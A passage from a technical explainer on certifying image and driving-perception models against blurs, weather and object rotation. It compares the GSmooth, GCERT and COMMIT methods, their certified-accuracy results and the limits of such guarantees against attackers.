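Here pA is the average probability of the top class and pB is that of the runner-up. F is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, F(pA) is 1.28 and F(pB) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64 in the units of the parameter.

The formula works because an attacker who changes the parameter by 0.3 only moves the centre of the random values from 0 to 0.3. Most of the values the defender then draws could easily have been drawn without the attack, so the average can only change gradually. In the worst case, F(pA) falls by 0.3/s = 0.6, from 1.28 to 0.68, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75. The runner-up's probability rises to at most 0.25. At a change of 0.64, both probabilities could reach 0.5, so the guarantee no longer holds.

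The defender estimates pA from a finite number of draws, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. The number of draws also limits R. If s is 0.5 and the model predicts the top class in all 100 draws, the defender can be 95% confident that pA is at least 0.970, so R is 0.94. With 1,000 draws, R could reach 1.37. More noise would also raise R if the probabilities stayed the same, but they usually get worse because the model has to label more heavily altered images.

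### Blurs that have no simple formula

Shifts and Gaussian blurs add up in the way the formula requires, but many other changes do not. Pixelating an image twice, for instance, is not generally the same as pixelating it once at some other strength. For such changes, Hao and colleagues train a surrogate, a network that imitates the transformation. It encodes the parameter θ and the image x separately, adds the two codes and turns the sum into an image:

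surrogate(θ, x) = H(E1(θ) + E2(x))

Because the surrogate adds the codes, part of the transformation behaves like a simple shift. A second source of random noise, which the defender adds to the codes, accounts for the rest. In the version that Hao and colleagues recommend for practical use, the radius is

R = (F(pA) − F(pB)) / 2M, with M = √(1/s1² + d²/s2²)

where s1 is the noise on the parameter, s2 is the noise on the codes, and d measures how far the transformation departs from simple addition at worst. If d is 0, this is the earlier formula. With s1 = 0.5, s2 = 0.2 and d = 0.3, M is 2.5, and R in the example falls from 0.64 to 0.51.

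The surrogate is imperfect, so Hao and colleagues also prove that the radius for the real transformation is greater than R(1 − Aε). Here ε limits the distance between the surrogate's image and the one produced by the real transformation, and A is a constant that does not depend on the classifier. If Aε is 0.1, a radius of 0.51 falls to 0.46. They conclude that the error is negligible in practice, and their results include the correction. But ε has to hold for every parameter value in the range, and a test on sample images finds only the largest error among those samples.

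The table gives the certified accuracy of GSmooth on handwritten digits and two sets of small photographs. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of 10.

| Change | Digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 97.7% | 82.5% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 91.0% | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Pixelation | 87.1% | 45.3% | 30.2% |
| Zoom blur | 93.9% | 44.6% | 14.2% |
| Rotational blur | 95.9% | 39.7% | 27.2% |
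| Defocus blur | 89.2% | 25.0% | 13.1% |

Each change has its own range, so the rows don't rank the changes by difficulty. None of the six earlier methods in the comparison could certify any of the last four changes. For rotation, which has a known formula, a method designed for such cases did slightly better than GSmooth, with 70.6% against 65.6% on CIFAR-10 for angles up to 10 degrees.

Hao and colleagues also attacked the smoothed CIFAR-10 models by searching for the most harmful parameter. Accuracy under attack was 25.5% for defocus blur and 45.0% for rotational blur. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified and attacked figures, so the certificate for defocus blur is nearly as strong as it could be. An ordinary classifier scored 16.6% and 33.1% under the same attacks. The gap was much larger for Gaussian blur, where the ordinary classifier scored 3.4% and the smoothed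 one 68.1%.

The paper illustrates the idea with snow, but its certified results include no snow, rain or shadows. Hao and colleagues name the graphics processors they used but give no running times. The defender has to train a surrogate and a classifier, then run the classifier on many altered copies of every image.

### Weather from a generator

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, present GCERT, which uses a generator to describe the change. If z is the latent code of an image and v is a direction in the latent space, the altered images are

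x′ = G(z + δv), for δ between 0 and a chosen maximum

All the codes lie on one straight segment, which GCERT follows through the generator and then through the perception model. Many networks combine linear steps with functions that have a kink, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network bends the segment at a finite number of points, so the output is a chain of straight pieces that a program can check one by one. The result is exact, so if the proof fails, some image on the segment changes the output. Yuan and colleagues consider smoothing less suitable for driving because its guarantee is only probabilistic.

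The segment must contain every image with the intended change and no others, which leads to two conditions. The first is independence, meaning that each direction changes only one property of the scene. If adding rain also moved the lane markings, the correct steering angle might change too. To find independent directions, Yuan and colleagues calculate how each part of the image responds to small changes in the code, remove the directions that have almost no effect, and split the rest into perpendicular directions. For a generator of face photographs, this yielded about 35 directions.

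The second condition is continuity, meaning that the image changes gradually with the code:

(1/C) · d(z, z′) ≤ D(G(z), G(z′)) ≤ C · d(z, z′)

Here d is the distance between two codes, D is the difference in content between their images, and C is a constant. The right-hand side rules out sudden jumps, and the left-hand side ensures that different codes give noticeably different images. Ordinary generators do not meet this condition, so GCERT retrains them with an extra term that keeps each image along a segment close to the image at the nearer end.

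D has no explicit formula, so nobody can measure it directly. Yuan and colleagues tested continuity on shifts, rotations, scaling and shears, where they could measure the object's outline, and every check passed. They did not test weather this way because the correct image is hard to establish. GCERT uses separate generators for rain and fog. Each takes a photograph and a number for the strength of the weather, and the range of that number replaces the segment in the latent space.

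The driving test used 500 dashcam images of 256 by 128 pixels and a network that predicts the steering angle. The table shows the share of images for which GCERT proved that the steering decision stays the same at weather strengths of up to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Weather | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 97.5% | 80.3% | 70.9% |
| Fog | 96.2% | 75.2% | 61.7% |

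For these larger images, GCERT used a faster, approximate method that encloses the possible outputs in a region larger than necessary. A proof could therefore fail either because the steering changed or because the region was too large, and the table does not separate the two cases.

Yuan and colleagues used the exact method to certify networks of three to six layers on 100 handwritten digits, which took between 1 and 4 seconds per image. On average, the most robust network kept its label for rotations of up to 90 degrees, and the least robust for up to 41 degrees. But they describe face photographs of 256 by 256 pixels as too large for current certification methods, and a Cityscapes frame has 32 times as many pixels.

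GCERT can also calculate what share of a segment leaves the output unchanged. When GCERT opened or closed the eyes in a face photograph or added glasses, a face-recognition network kept its decision on 60% to 70% of the segment. When it turned the face, the share was at least 97.6%. Such shares are useful when the variation is random, but not against an attacker, who would choose an image from the rest of the segment.

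### Turning the car ahead

A cross-check between camera and lidar can reveal an attack but provides no proof. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, present what they describe as the first certificate for models that combine the two sensors. Their attacker may turn the car ahead to any angle within a range, or place it at any distance within a range, and both sensors record the result. For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, COMMIT works as follows:

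1. Divide the range into 600 steps of 0.1 degrees, and produce the camera image and the lidar points for each step.
2. Add random noise to both inputs 1,000 times per step, and run the model each time.
3. From these outputs, calculate a lower limit for the model's confidence that a car is present, valid for every angle within the step.
4. Take the lowest of the 600 limits.

The smoothed model's output is the median over the noisy runs. To cover the angles between two steps, COMMIT uses a lower percentile q in place of the median:

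q = N(−√(Mx²/sx² + Mp²/sp²))

N is the normal distribution function, and sx and sp are the noise levels for the image and the lidar points. Mx and Mp are the largest distances between the inputs at any angle and those at the nearest step. If Mx/sx is 0.6 and Mp/sp is 0.8, the root is 1 and q is 0.16. So if the 16th percentile of the confidence is at least 0.8 at every step, the median is at least 0.8 at every angle. COMMIT similarly computes upper and lower bounds on the position, size and angle of the box, and uses them to derive the smallest possible overlap with the true box.

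The proof assumes that, within a very small step, no two images differ by more than the images at the step's two ends, and that the same holds for the lidar points. Huang and colleagues call this assumption hard to prove and support it with measurements on randomly chosen image pairs.

They tested four models on 62 scenes from the driving simulator Carla, with camera images of only 64 by 87 pixels. The table shows the share of scenes in which the smoothed model's box overlapped the true box with an IoU of at least 0.5. The results are certified except in the last column, which shows the results of an attack that tried 6,000 angles.

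| Model | Sensors | Certified, ±10° | Certified, ±20° | Certified, ±30° | Attacked, ±30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 100% | 100% | 0% | 55% |
| CLOCs | Both | 100% | 69% | 53% | 98% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper reports a 53.23% improvement from combining sensors. This figure is for CLOCs at 30 degrees, which had certified boxes in 33 of 62 scenes, compared with none for either single-sensor model. It does not apply to sensor fusion in general, because FocalsConv also combines both sensors and had no certified boxes at any of these angles. Up to 20 degrees, lidar alone did better than CLOCs. The zero for SECOND at 30 degrees also overstates its weakness, since its boxes were still good enough in 55% of scenes under attack. Part of the improvement may therefore be due to a looser proof for SECOND than for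 CLOCs.

The ranking changed when the model only had to report a car with confidence of at least 0.8. At 30 degrees, the certified share was 100% for FocalsConv, 76% for MonoCon, 50% for CLOCs and 0% for SECOND. A planner that relied on FocalsConv would have a guarantee that the model reports the car, but not that it places the box correctly. When the car's distance varied between 10 and 15 metres, CLOCs had certified boxes in 48% of scenes and the other three models had none.

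Certifying one scene against rotation requires 600,000 runs of the model, which would take 100 minutes at 100 runs a second. Huang and colleagues intend the procedure for use before a car goes on the road, when the time matters less.

### An attacker with a different generator

These proofs cover a generative attack only if the attacker's image belongs to the certified set. For GCERT, that set contains the outputs of one generator along one direction, starting from one image. An attacker who uses another generator, or another direction in the same one, will almost always produce an image outside the set. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that GCERT cannot certify changes its generator never saw in training. They consider this a limit of all certification tools and suggest retraining the generator, which often takes only a few dozen images. Retraining helps against known kinds of change, but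 a defender has no examples of an unknown attack to train on.

The error term in GSmooth shows how a guarantee weakens when the attacker's generator differs from the defender's. The attacker's fog can be treated as the real transformation and the defender's fog as the surrogate. The radius R(1 − Aε) shrinks as the two kinds of fog differ more, and the guarantee disappears once Aε reaches 1. ε is a distance over the whole image, so small differences add up. A typical difference of 0.02 per value, on a scale of 0 to 1, puts two versions of a CIFAR-10 image 1.1 apart and two versions of a Cityscapes frame 50 apart.

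An input can also fall outside the certified set by combining changes. Suppose a model makes a mistake once the strengths of rain and fog add up to more than 1.2. The defender can certify the model for rain alone and for fog alone, each up to the maximum of 1, but the model fails when both are at 0.7. GCERT's threat model allows only one kind of change at a time, so its certificates would not reveal this failure.

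Smoothing can cover combinations of changes if the defender includes all the parameters from the start, as Hao and colleagues did with brightness and contrast. But when R limits the combined length of the changes, changing more parameters leaves less room for each change. With R = 0.64, the guarantee covers changes of 0.3 in each of four parameters, which have a combined length of 0.6, but not in each of five, where the length is 0.67. MIRAGE shifts whole latent codes, and for a code of 10,000 numbers, the same R would cover a typical shift of only 0.0064 in each.

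A certificate that a model's output stays constant is unsuitable for changes that alter the correct output. Yuan and colleagues left rotations and changes of content out of their driving test because these would often alter the road and therefore the correct steering angle. An attack that adds a car has the same problem, since the certificate would prove that the car does not affect the output, which is the right behavior only if the car is fake.

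None of the three papers measures how its certified models perform on images from an attacker's own generator. The certified outputs are also simpler than the outputs in many of the attacks on street scenes. The papers certify a label, a steering decision or the box around one car, but not a segmentation or a road map.

### Rejecting what the model cannot certify

A certified model can also serve as a detector. The defender chooses a radius and rejects any incoming image that the model fails to certify at that radius. This is similar to the detector in the converse of Tramèr's theorem. With smoothing, the method works because the limit on how fast the probabilities can change applies in both directions. If the received image has a certified radius of 0.64 and the attacker changed the parameter by less than that, the smoothed model gives the original image the same label.

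GCERT's segments run in only one direction. If an attacker has added fog to a frame, a proof that adding more fog does not change the model's output does not show what the output would be on the clear original. The defender would have to certify the removal of fog instead. GCERT's method of training weather generators also produces a generator for the reverse change, but the proof would apply only if that generator recovered the original frame closely enough.

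For example, suppose the correct label never changes, but an ordinary model switches to a wrong label once the strength of some change exceeds 1. With s = 0.5, the radius of the smoothed model equals the distance to this switching point. If the defender requires a radius of 0.6, the detector accepts only images at least 0.6 from the switching point.

| Strength of the change | Smoothed label | Radius | Decision |
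|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | right | 1.0 | accept |
| 0.5 | right | 0.5 | reject |
| 1.2 | wrong | 0.2 | reject |
| 2.0 | wrong | 1.0 | accept |

The detector catches the attack at 1.2. At 2.0, the attack is so far past the switching point that the wrong label has as large a radius as the right label had in the clean image. A successful certificate therefore does not show that the attacker stayed within the range. An adaptive attacker could search for images on which the model is wrong over a wide range.

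Like the detector in Tramèr's converse, this one rejects clean images close to the switching point. A clean frame 0.4 from that point would fail the test even though its label is right. In GCERT's driving test, the rule would have rejected 2.5% of unaltered images if the defender had required a proof for light rain, and 38.3% for heavy fog. At ten frames a second, that is 15 and 230 false alarms a minute. Some of these come from the approximate method and would disappear with a tighter proof, while the rest come from scenes where fog would change the steering. The defender can reduce false alarms by certifying a smaller range, but then the guarantee covers fewer attacks.

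The test is also hard to run in a moving car. At 10 frames per second, smoothing with 1,000 draws per frame would require 10,000 runs of the model every second. COMMIT needs the camera image and lidar points for the car ahead at 600 different angles, which a simulator can produce but a car on the road cannot record.
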